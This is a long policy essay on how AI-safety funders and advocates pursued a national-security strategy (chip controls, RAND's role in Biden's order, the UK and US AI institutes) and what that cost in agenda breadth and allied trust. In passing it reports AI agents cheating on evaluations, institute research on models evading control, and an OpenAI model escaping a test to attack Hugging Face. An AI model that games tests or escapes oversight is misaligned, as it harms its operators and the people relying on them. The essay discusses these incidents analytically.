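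Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, suggests that Horizon had a diverse set of funders. Horizon received $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, and only 39 percent came from Good Ventures. However, nearly half came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which mostly pass on other people's gifts and don't have to name the donors. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many independent donors Horizon has.

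Some effective altruists took the Politico story as a smear. The forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* says it implied that the movement was extending "shadowy tendrils" into government. One commenter was less dismissive and thought the movement should discuss its funders' closeness to AI companies. The commenter cited a complaint that the funders would not pay for public campaigns to pause AI because they might lose influence.

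### RAND and the White House

Politico's second story, in December 2023, was about RAND's part in Biden's executive order. A RAND spokesperson replied that the organisation exists to research important topics and share its findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the case against RAND in a letter to Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the executive order days before Biden signed it, and that a spokesperson had then described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported that RAND provided "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that contained the reporting rule. Cruz added that the order adopted all six recommendations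 that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

That last point also counts partly in RAND's favour, because Alstott had argued for those measures in public six weeks before the order. Think tanks also often give officials draft text. But Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, partly for work on AI risk, and Matheny was one of five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic. The White House could have disclosed that an organisation with those ties was helping to write rules for AI companies.

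Cruz got several things wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He described Matheny as a current trustee, though Matheny had left in December 2023. He also treated the order as a plan to control speech, though its reporting rule only required developers to provide information. The letter could still do harm, because in January 2025 Cruz became chairman of the committee that oversees NIST, where the government's AI testers work.

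In a later story about the chip controls, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the Washington Examiner used released government records to show how Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow university staff. Open Philanthropy had been paying for nearly all of CSET's work. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021, and Anthropic later supported the controls that Buchanan helped design.

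The records weaken part of the charge. They show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so Open Philanthropy did not end up paying for his time in the White House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The Examiner concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them. That is probably what happened here, but a milder complaint still applies. If a rich donor builds an institute around experts who share the donor's views, those views will reach the White House more often than equally good ones without a donor.

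### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates. Sacks used the term slightly differently, to mean that the company scares officials into adopting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

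Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted Sacks's attack, called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

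Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the government. Kahn (2026) recounts the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would handicap the United States against China. Kahn countered that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

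The exemptions are a fairly good answer for small startups. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, warns about a ten-person company facing complex compliance rules, but a company that size could hardly afford to train a model large enough to fall under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The exemptions do less for a company that is large enough to be covered but still trying to catch up. Annual audits would take a bigger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's, which was running at about $65 billion a year by August.

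Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed California's first safety bill, SB 1047, and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. Anthropic did say, after SB 1047 was amended, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted crushing rules would have backed the stronger bill from the start. Anthropic might have acted as it did because it wanted rules it could comfortably live with, or because it honestly thought the first bill was badly drafted.

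There is some evidence on the fear-mongering half of the charge. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times word count of official statements, articles and social media posts from 2026. Five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The count can't show whether the speakers believed what they said. If Anthropic was trying to scare the government into helping it, though, the plan went badly wrong in June, when the government made it withdraw its two best models.

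Anthropic has also told investors that its position could cost it money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance. This is weak evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it still fits poorly with the idea that talking about danger is a reliable way to make money.

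### Anthropic's stake in chip controls

Anthropic's support for chip controls is easier to attribute to self-interest than its support for safety rules. Safety rules burden Anthropic itself, while chip controls mostly burden its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Amodei says the company gives up significant revenue by refusing to serve firms under Chinese control, but that loss results from its own policy, not from the chip controls.

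Anthropic has asked for more protection as its value has grown. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, became the company's head of national security. In his December 2025 Senate testimony on competition with China, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he introduced Anthropic as the world's fourth-most valuable private company. By June 2026, the company was preparing to go public and asking Washington for help against Alibaba. It was complaining about large-scale distillation of its models, which Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* was not covered by existing export controls.

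Yet Anthropic's commercial interest can't explain where the policy came from. CSET published a paper recommending tighter semiconductor controls in February 2020, and Matheny urged a House committee to support controls on chipmaking equipment that September. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and did not release a chatbot until 2023. Its interests may explain how hard it later lobbied for the controls.

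The company also has something to lose from hostility between the two countries. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of its filing, lists the risk that Washington might further restrict the company's dealings with customers linked to China. The main opponent of the controls has an even plainer financial motive. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* describes a lobbying battle between chipmakers and model developers. The financial motives on both sides don't help anyone decide which side is right about the chips.

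People wanted to hear from someone with no stake in the answer, and the advocates had trouble finding such a person. Many of the think tanks and fellowships that could have filled this role took money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, owned part of Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved that stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits from it personally, but his charitable money now depends partly on Anthropic's success.

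This problem is likely to get worse. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and he expects many of them to spend money on safety policy. He thinks that if all the money goes through a few groups associated with effective altruism, opponents will find it easy to attack those groups. He has already seen this in New York, where $19 million went to support a safety-minded candidate for Congress, who lost after a rival group spent heavily against him. Leicht says such contests have led some politicians to avoid AI altogether.

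### Allies with a different reason

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, argued in 2024 that effective altruist think tanks had used their access to the Biden White House to promote a "hawkish anti-China agenda". Most critics of the movement's influence had focused on its effects inside the United States, but Jacobin argued that its role in raising economic hostility toward China was more dangerous. It pointed out that White House officials in a position to shape the 2022 export controls had written at length, while at CSET, about using such controls to slow China's progress in AI.

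That part is accurate, and nobody hid it. Saif Khan of CSET told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips, and he joined the National Security Council a month later. In the same testimony, he called for working with China to avoid a race in which both sides neglect safety. The 2022 rules cited nuclear weapons, advanced missiles and surveillance as reasons for restricting chips. An outsider reading them would have found a case against China's government and very little about losing control of AI.

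In 2026 Jacobin went further and argued that the White House and Anthropic were less divided than the June shutdown suggested, because both saw AI as part of a contest between great powers. They do largely see chips that way. But Anthropic had just risked billions of dollars in business by refusing to drop its limits on military use, which suggests it cared about more than winning that contest.

Silicon Ranch, which defends the controls, admits that their supporters include researchers worried about existential risk, people who regard China as an enemy or an unethical state, and protectionists. Its author says the first two motives partly apply, hoping that controls will reduce existential risk and hinder surveillance by authoritarian governments. Many people presumably have similarly mixed motives, so there may be no single real reason for their support.

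Effective altruists have argued among themselves about this since at least 2023, when some discussed an earlier Jacobin article. Several thought the article exaggerated the economic damage from the controls and defined the movement too broadly by including people like Eric Schmidt. One of these critics still agreed that CSET had contributed a great deal to the controls, and found the growing tension with China fairly concerning.

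The dispute sharpened after a congressional commission proposed in late 2024 that the United States pursue artificial general intelligence with a programme like the Manhattan Project. Some members of the movement asked whether its policy specialists had encouraged this. Others remembered CSET as a calming influence that had shown Washington how far behind Chinese AI was. One member skimmed the commission's list of witnesses and found two from CSET, neither of whom clearly favoured a race.

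The main disagreement was over the chip controls. Defenders said the controls held China back without speeding America up. Critics answered that cutting off a country's chips is a hostile act that makes a race more likely, whatever the intention. One critic said they now expected the movement's future policy work to do more harm than good, because they had seen it celebrate the controls as a success.

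A disagreement about values lay behind this. One side argued that encouraging a race is reckless if there is even a 5 percent chance that AI will be very hard to align. The other side, as its opponents described it, thought a powerful AI aligned with the Chinese government's values would be about as bad as one that nobody controlled. Someone who believes that can accept a fair amount of risk to build powerful AI first.

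Participants also noticed that people working in Washington seemed more hawkish than the rest of the movement. One suggested that people there are heavily penalised for saying both that AI will be extremely powerful and that beating China to it isn't urgent, so those in policy jobs gradually stopped saying it. If this is right, the strategy changed some of the advocates as well as their reputation. But this account rests on personal impressions, and several participants warned that they were partly repeating rumours.

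The doubts remained when Trump allowed H200 sales to China. A forum user, alesziegler, asked what was so bad for humanity about the decision and wrote that arguments against it from people they respected "just don't make sense".

Outsiders can infer people's motives from what they support when fear of AI and the desire to beat China favor different policies. Someone who mainly fears AI should want limits on American companies too, and should care whether a lead over China gives more time for safety, while someone who mainly wants to beat China should resist anything that slows those companies down. Amodei gave some evidence of the first motive in 2026 when he endorsed binding tests that could block Anthropic's own models. Hardly anyone had to make such a choice in the years when chip controls were almost the only binding measure on offer.

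### Who trusted the advocates less, and who trusted them more

The evidence here is anecdotal. It consists of letters, posts and articles, mostly by people with a position to defend, and it shows who complained but not how many people changed their minds.

The loudest complaints came from the technology right, but the security strategy probably didn't cause them. Sacks was angry about state laws and later about a possible regulator, and would presumably have been just as angry if advocates had never approached the Pentagon. Amodei used security work as a defense in his 2025 reply, citing Anthropic's Pentagon agreement and agreeing with the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley about keeping chips from China. Four months later Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The technology world was never united on this, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic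 in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

The connection is more direct on the left, because Jacobin objected to the chip controls themselves. Advocates might have worked with those of its readers who want strict rules for AI companies, although defenders could reply that a socialist magazine's readers were unlikely allies for a project funded by a technology billionaire.

There is less evidence about academic researchers. In its interview with Zwetsloot, the Chronicle mentioned AI experts who thought Open Philanthropy's network focused too much on distant risks and too little on present harms. They objected to the network's priorities, and might have objected just as much if it had worked through civilian agencies.

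The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that the industry faced "a crisis of trust" because it had not delivered the benefits it promised. They were arguing about AI companies, and few voters are likely to have heard of CSET or Horizon.

Advocates' proposals did, however, do well with Republicans in Congress who worry about China. Wired-GOV's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export-control bills in April 2026. These votes don't show that the advocates had credibility, because members who already wanted to keep chips from China did not have to trust anyone's views on AI risk to support the bills. It would be stronger evidence of credibility if members had accepted something they disliked, such as limits on American developers, because safety advocates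 told them it was necessary. Cotton and Hawley's agreement with Amodei on chips is not evidence of that kind.

Security officials hired people like Matheny for senior jobs, which is a stronger sign of trust. But many of those jobs were in the Biden administration, and some of those hiring came from the same small network.

Concern about dangerous models has since spread well beyond that network. Leicht doubts that opponents can dismiss the Trump administration's most hawkish officials as safety activists, and says Emil Michael "doesn't really read as an Effective Altruist". Michael also wrote the memo in which he called Anthropic a risk to the military, so an official can take the danger of AI seriously without trusting the people who spent years warning about it.

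## What the strategy cost in breadth of agenda

People who work in national security look for someone to stop, and their legal powers and training mostly concern hostile states, criminals and weapons. An AI model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen fits easily into that work, but a hiring tool that gives older applicants lower scores does not, because nobody intended the harm and intelligence reports would not help anyone find it.

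There is a good argument for letting security bodies specialise. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explained that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university can check a chatbot for bias but can't compare its answers about weapons with classified files.

An agency may also take up a subject only because an enemy is involved. The duties CAISI received in June 2025 don't cover political slant in AI models generally. But when the center evaluated DeepSeek's models that September, it found that they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

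Open Philanthropy's plan in 2019 was to make security officials worry more about accidents, which involve no adversary. Loss of control is a kind of accident, although a model that resists its operators somewhat resembles an adversary. A fair test of the plan is therefore whether the institutes kept working on loss of control.

### The missions before and after

Britain's 2023 document set the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast progress in AI. The institute planned early tests in four areas: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological effects and damage to democracy.

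On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the name of the UK's AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

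The Biden administration had said its institute would address risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, and had also wanted it to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept only national security from those three risks.

| Subject | Britain, November 2023 | Britain since February 2025 | United States since June 2025 |
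|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | One of four areas for tests | Several research areas | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Excluded | Not named |
| Disinformation and influence | Named | Research on human influence | Foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Privacy | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Effects on jobs | Minister's foreword only | Not named | Not named |
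| Competition with foreign AI | Not named | Not named | Named |

Bias and discrimination dropped out of both missions. Misinformation partly remained, though the American mission covers it only where a foreign adversary is involved. Labor effects were never really part of either mission. The British minister mentioned them in 2023 but gave the British institute no tests to run on them, and Biden's executive order had assigned the subject to the Labor Department and the president's economists.

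British officials played down the change. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That seems inconsistent with the 2023 document, which gave societal impacts the same standing as loss of control. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute also announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. Summerfield is still a research director there, and the institute still studies how AI might influence people's views, so it seems to have dropped only part of that programme.

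### Whether loss of control kept its place

In Britain it did. Kyle's letter cited a 2025 international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AISI now gives seven examples of its research areas, and three of them concern loss of control:

- Alignment: how reliably AI systems behave as their makers intend
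- Control: how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned
- Autonomy: whether a system could copy itself, do its own AI research or evade attempts to control it

In 2023 loss of control was one of four areas. Counting areas is weak evidence, since it doesn't show how many people work on each, but there is no sign that the security label pushed the subject out. The AI Security Institute's current mission sentence mentions security only in the institute's name. The stated aim is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

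The American center's mission is much less favourable to work on loss of control. Lutnick had told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". In mid-2025 the evidence for loss of control came mostly from laboratory experiments, so an official could easily have decided that the risk didn't qualify. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the center's five focus areas as the adoption of AI in the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Of these, perhaps only secure deployment bears on loss of control.

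The center's actual work has been somewhat broader. It has published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is a small and fairly harmless example of a system pursuing something its makers did not intend. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop for more than 400 people on AI incidents. As NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) explains, it covered malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.)

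Loss of control returned to the American agenda in October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It gave developers voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operators' controls or human oversight.

By then an internal OpenAI model had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The workshop came before that incident, so the incident alone can't explain the government's interest. But NIST still describes the center's duties almost exactly as Lutnick did in June 2025, and doesn't mention loss of control.

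The US and British governments moved their AI institutes toward security within four months of each other, and only the British institute kept loss of control among its stated priorities. A focus on security evidently doesn't have to exclude that subject. It helps if a minister has publicly said that it matters, and if the institute has enough staff to work on more than immediate threats such as cyberattacks.

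### The charge that "safety" lost its meaning

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, makes a different complaint. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced the methods of safety engineering with looser ones under the same names. They call this "safety revisionism" and think it makes dangerous military uses of AI easier to approve.

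They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped develop civilian nuclear power. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is a technical job, from deciding how much risk to accept, which in a democracy belongs to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then design a plant to meet a limit they had not chosen for their own convenience.

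Modern engineers express such limits partly through Safety Integrity Levels. At level 1, a protective system fails between 1 and 10 percent of the times it has to act. Each higher level cuts this rate by a factor of ten, so a level 4 system fails at most once in 10,000 times. The required level depends on a simple division:

acceptable failure rate = accidents society accepts per year ÷ dangerous situations per year

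Suppose pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once a year and regulators accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The relief valve may fail at most 0.02 percent of the time, which requires level 3.

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets such a limit for one use in one setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to produce targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target someone else has set. They also object to basing military use on general tests of a model's abilities. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody certifies a vehicle for every purpose.

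The complaint about missing thresholds is well founded. CAISI's DeepSeek V4 evaluation ranked models against one another without stating what score would be too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act is precise about how large a catastrophe has to be, but even it leaves the maximum acceptable probability of one to a private verifier.

In CAISI's 2025 tests, American models answered 8 percent of malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak. A relief valve with that failure rate would be at safety integrity level 1, the lowest level in safety engineering. The comparison is rough because, unlike pressure in a tank, an attacker can look for weak points by trying new jailbreaks. This makes a fixed failure rate harder to define for AI, and the true rate is probably higher than 8 percent.

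The argument is weaker as a criticism of the government institutes. Britain stated in 2023 that its tests would not designate any system as "safe" and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon does not show whether the army can rely on it to choose targets. The danger Khlaaf and Myers West describe arises if officials assume that it does. They report that a Pentagon task force on generative AI did take the general approach, and that it led to a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

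The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interprets the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn toward the military use of frontier AI. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess the dangerous scientific abilities of AI models. The defence ministry may also learn something useful from this work, but Kyle's account fits the institute's published research better.

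Khlaaf and Myers West also group together people with very different aims, portraying AI safety advocates as trying to speed up military adoption. But Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business in 2026 partly because Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons, an argument they might have made themselves. Their description of loss of control as speculative is also harder to defend now that OpenAI's model has attacked Hugging Face.

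Little of this is a cost of the security strategy in particular. DeepMind wrote its own definitions, and a civilian regulator could have copied them just as easily. The strategy has more effect on who can find the mistakes because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, military classification adds to the secrecy that companies already maintain.

### What classification does

In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, Leicht thinks governments will take control of frontier AI because it threatens their monopoly on violence. He previously treated securitisation as a prophecy that people could refuse to fulfil. He calls his attitude "optimistic fatalism" because he still hopes to influence how widely governments share that control.

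Leicht expects secrecy to reinforce itself. Once information about a model is classified, an intelligence agency can argue that only its own staff have the knowledge and security clearances to make the next decision. That decision produces more secret information, which strengthens the agency's argument for making later ones. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA uses a classified process to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Leicht doubts that the NSA will stop at labelling them, because officials who see a model first can also delay its release by returning calls late or drawing out the tests.

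Classification prevents outside researchers from checking evaluations. CAISI published its results for DeepSeek V4, so anyone can see that two benchmarks make up two-fifths of the score. If the NSA weights a secret hacking test badly, only people with clearances can notice, and most of them work for the government.

Courts can do somewhat more. A judge may read secret evidence in private, though the other side may never get to answer it. The government can also claim the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1953 after a military plane crash killed three civilian engineers. The Court did not read the accident report before letting the Air Force withhold it. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. By contrast, Judge Lin could use a public ruling to set out the weaknesses of the Pentagon's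 four-page memo about Anthropic, so even people who disagreed with her could see her reasons.

Voters depend on researchers, courts and Congress to tell them what happened. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they can't repeat them to constituents. Leicht worries that outsiders who come to the White House to discuss the risks of a future GPT-7 will find all the officials "in the Situation Room instead".

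He would rather change officials' incentives a little than try to stop them. He first proposes keeping civilian agencies involved, because political oversight still works to some extent while they are. He is encouraged by CAISI, which recovered from what looked like a "deathbed" by doing its job well. He also wants protection for whistleblowers and a body that can investigate AI incidents and demand evidence without regulating anyone, like the board that investigates plane crashes. He argues that Congress should pass something like the FRONTIER Act soon, because laws written after a shock tend to give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did.

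Leicht's other main proposal is to build up independent evaluators. If outside organisations are better than the NSA at testing models, officials will find it harder to claim that only the government has the expertise. After the Hugging Face attack, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research got the job of evaluating what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and he says many safety advocates would have felt much worse about an intelligence agency doing it.

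Both proposals have run into difficulties. Two months after the essay, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Kratsios and Cairncross both hold posts that require Senate confirmation, which gives Congress some influence over them, but the move still brings the testers closer to people who might want a particular result. Outside evaluators need someone to give them access to the models, and they need security clearances to test anything officials classify. Some also depend on the movement's money; Open Philanthropy, for example, has been a major funder of Redwood.

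Leicht's measures would spread power more widely, but most would do little to broaden the agenda. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would look only at catastrophic risk, so a frontier model that discriminated against job applicants would pass.

### Who else took up the remaining harms

Defenders of the strategy can reply that others were already dealing with such harms. Kyle told Parliament that his department was tackling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, or methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy. American states have passed laws on AI in hiring, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a Labor Department hub to study AI's effects on jobs.

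The British replacement, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, began in 2023 with up to £400,000 of government money, while the AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. Such programmes also lack the institute's most unusual asset, access to leading models before release, so if a new model treats people differently by race, the British government will probably find out only when the public does.

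The institute may not be the best body to address bias. Whether a model discriminates in hiring depends on the employer's instructions, the applicants and what a manager does with the result. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can judge a system's safety apart from its use, and the same reasoning suggests that bias belongs mostly with the regulators of employment, lending and housing. An institute that tried to cover all of these areas might have done it badly. The British institute had only 23 technical researchers in 2024, and the American one has always been small.

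The claim that a narrow mission kept the institutes alive applies mainly to the United States. Some Republicans had wanted to close the American institute. MacKenzie credited bipartisan support with keeping its core mission going, and a mission that included work on bias might have lost some of that support. Nobody seems to have threatened the British institute. Kyle said its new name brought it into line with public expectations, and he announced the name three days after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain may have wanted to please Washington, though Kyle did not give that as a reason.

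### Who narrowed the agenda

Some narrowing happened before either government changed. In November 2023, under a Conservative prime minister, the UK government focused its first AI safety summit on misuse and loss of control, and pointed to bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe for other harms. Misuse and loss of control were the safety movement's two main worries, so the movement plausibly influenced that choice. Yet the institute the government launched that month still planned to test for bias.

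In the United States, the change of government explains more of the narrowing. The 2025 AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary risk framework, which was written for companies of all kinds and had little to do with security agencies. The center's new mission also omitted loss of control. Safety advocates are unlikely to have written it, since that was the danger they feared most.

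Advocates could be responsible in a less direct way. By presenting national security as the reason to have an institute, they may have made its other work look optional, so that a new minister could cut that work without appearing to weaken the institute. This could have happened even if they never asked anyone to drop its work on bias.

Dated drafts of the two mission statements, showing who changed them, would answer part of the question. Records of staff time would help more. If British researchers were spending almost no time on bias by the summer of 2024, then Hogarth was right about the institute's focus, and the new name only made an earlier choice public. If they stopped working on bias in February 2025, ministers made the choice, and the remaining question would be who persuaded them that security was enough.

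## What the strategy cost in international trust

Britain kept loss of control on the agenda of its institute, AISI, but for about two weeks in autumn 2026 the White House tried to keep new American models away from it. In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers to stop giving AISI models before release. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the administration reasoned that the United States should be the first to check these systems because their developers are American. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere with American models. The companies raised no objection, and Anthropic limited AISI's work on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

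The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that developers could again share unreleased models with the British.

The interruption was short, and nothing links it to chip controls or to anything safety advocates asked for. But it shows how easily AISI could lose access to American models. The companies grant that access voluntarily, and a White House request with no apparent legal force was enough to make at least one of them pull back. AISI also has several times as many technical staff as its American counterpart, so a model that only the Americans test is tested less thoroughly.

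### The network of institutes

Both institutes belong to an international network that the Biden administration convened in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members compare methods and run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model to see whether they get the same results.

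In December 2025 the group followed the American institute in dropping "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Cairo Review had warned in 2025 that Washington's focus on containing China might "fully derail" cooperation among the institutes. That warning looked too pessimistic at the time of the renaming, since the United States was still a member and the technical work continued.

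China has never been a member of the network. The Cairo Review essay argues that no guardrails can work globally without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, which is hard to dispute. It also blames American policy for blocking an international safety regime. That is less certain, because China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at Britain's summit in November 2023, thirteen months after the first chip controls. Signing a declaration requires little of a government, however. China also had no obvious counterpart to send when the network began. It presented one at the Paris summit in February 2025, an association of several Chinese organisations that work on testing models and reducing risks such as fraud.

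### How allies reacted to the June shutdown

Allied governments had a much more obvious grievance in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to withdraw both models worldwide. Two days later the European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that she also thought the episode showed why Europe needed to depend less on foreign technology.

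Shortly before the G7 summit in Evian, France, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the group's other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" that Washington had tried to treat foreign users differently.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had a more mixed reaction. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but described the order as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He accepted the safety concern but objected to a remedy that treated people differently by nationality. An order that applied equally to Americans would also have annoyed foreign customers, but it would have been much easier to defend as a safety measure.

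Leaders at the summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected foreigners access to advanced American models, partly to help them find weaknesses in their own computer systems. The Jerusalem Post reports that the talks were mainly with Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the order, and that the partners might be countries or companies. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's* Mythos. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

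Some of the anger predated the order. The Commission had announced measures to promote European AI earlier that month. Macron promised more money for French AI companies as insurance in case cooperation failed, the clearest policy change anyone announced in response to the shutdown.

### Did the shutdown push customers toward other models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the strategy damaged international trust. They point to three launches within days of the order, by the Chinese developer Z.ai, the city government of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese company Sakana AI. They treat all three as responses to American policy, writing that "none of this was coincidence."

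The announcements were probably responses, at least in part, but the products can't have been. Z.ai gave its paying subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and released the weights three days later (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The model has 753 billion parameters and followed two earlier versions of similar size. Z.ai could not have trained it overnight, though it could have written a statement in that time. In the statement, which a commenter copied into a Hacker News discussion started by aloknnikhil, the company's founder calls the sudden restriction of certain models "deeply regrettable" and says that science should be global.

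Sakana's launch follows the same pattern. The company was already inviting people to test its product, Fugu, in April, in a post titled *Sakana Fugu*, and nearly 500 people had used it before the June launch. The launch text, also called *Sakana Fugu*, mentions the controls on Anthropic's models and offers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Export controls are still a risk for Fugu, because it is a model that passes difficult tasks to a pool of other models and combines their answers. If one developer cuts off access, Fugu can use another. But if the Commerce Department restricted several American developers at once, Fugu would lose much of its quality, unless Sakana had by then added enough open models and models of its own.

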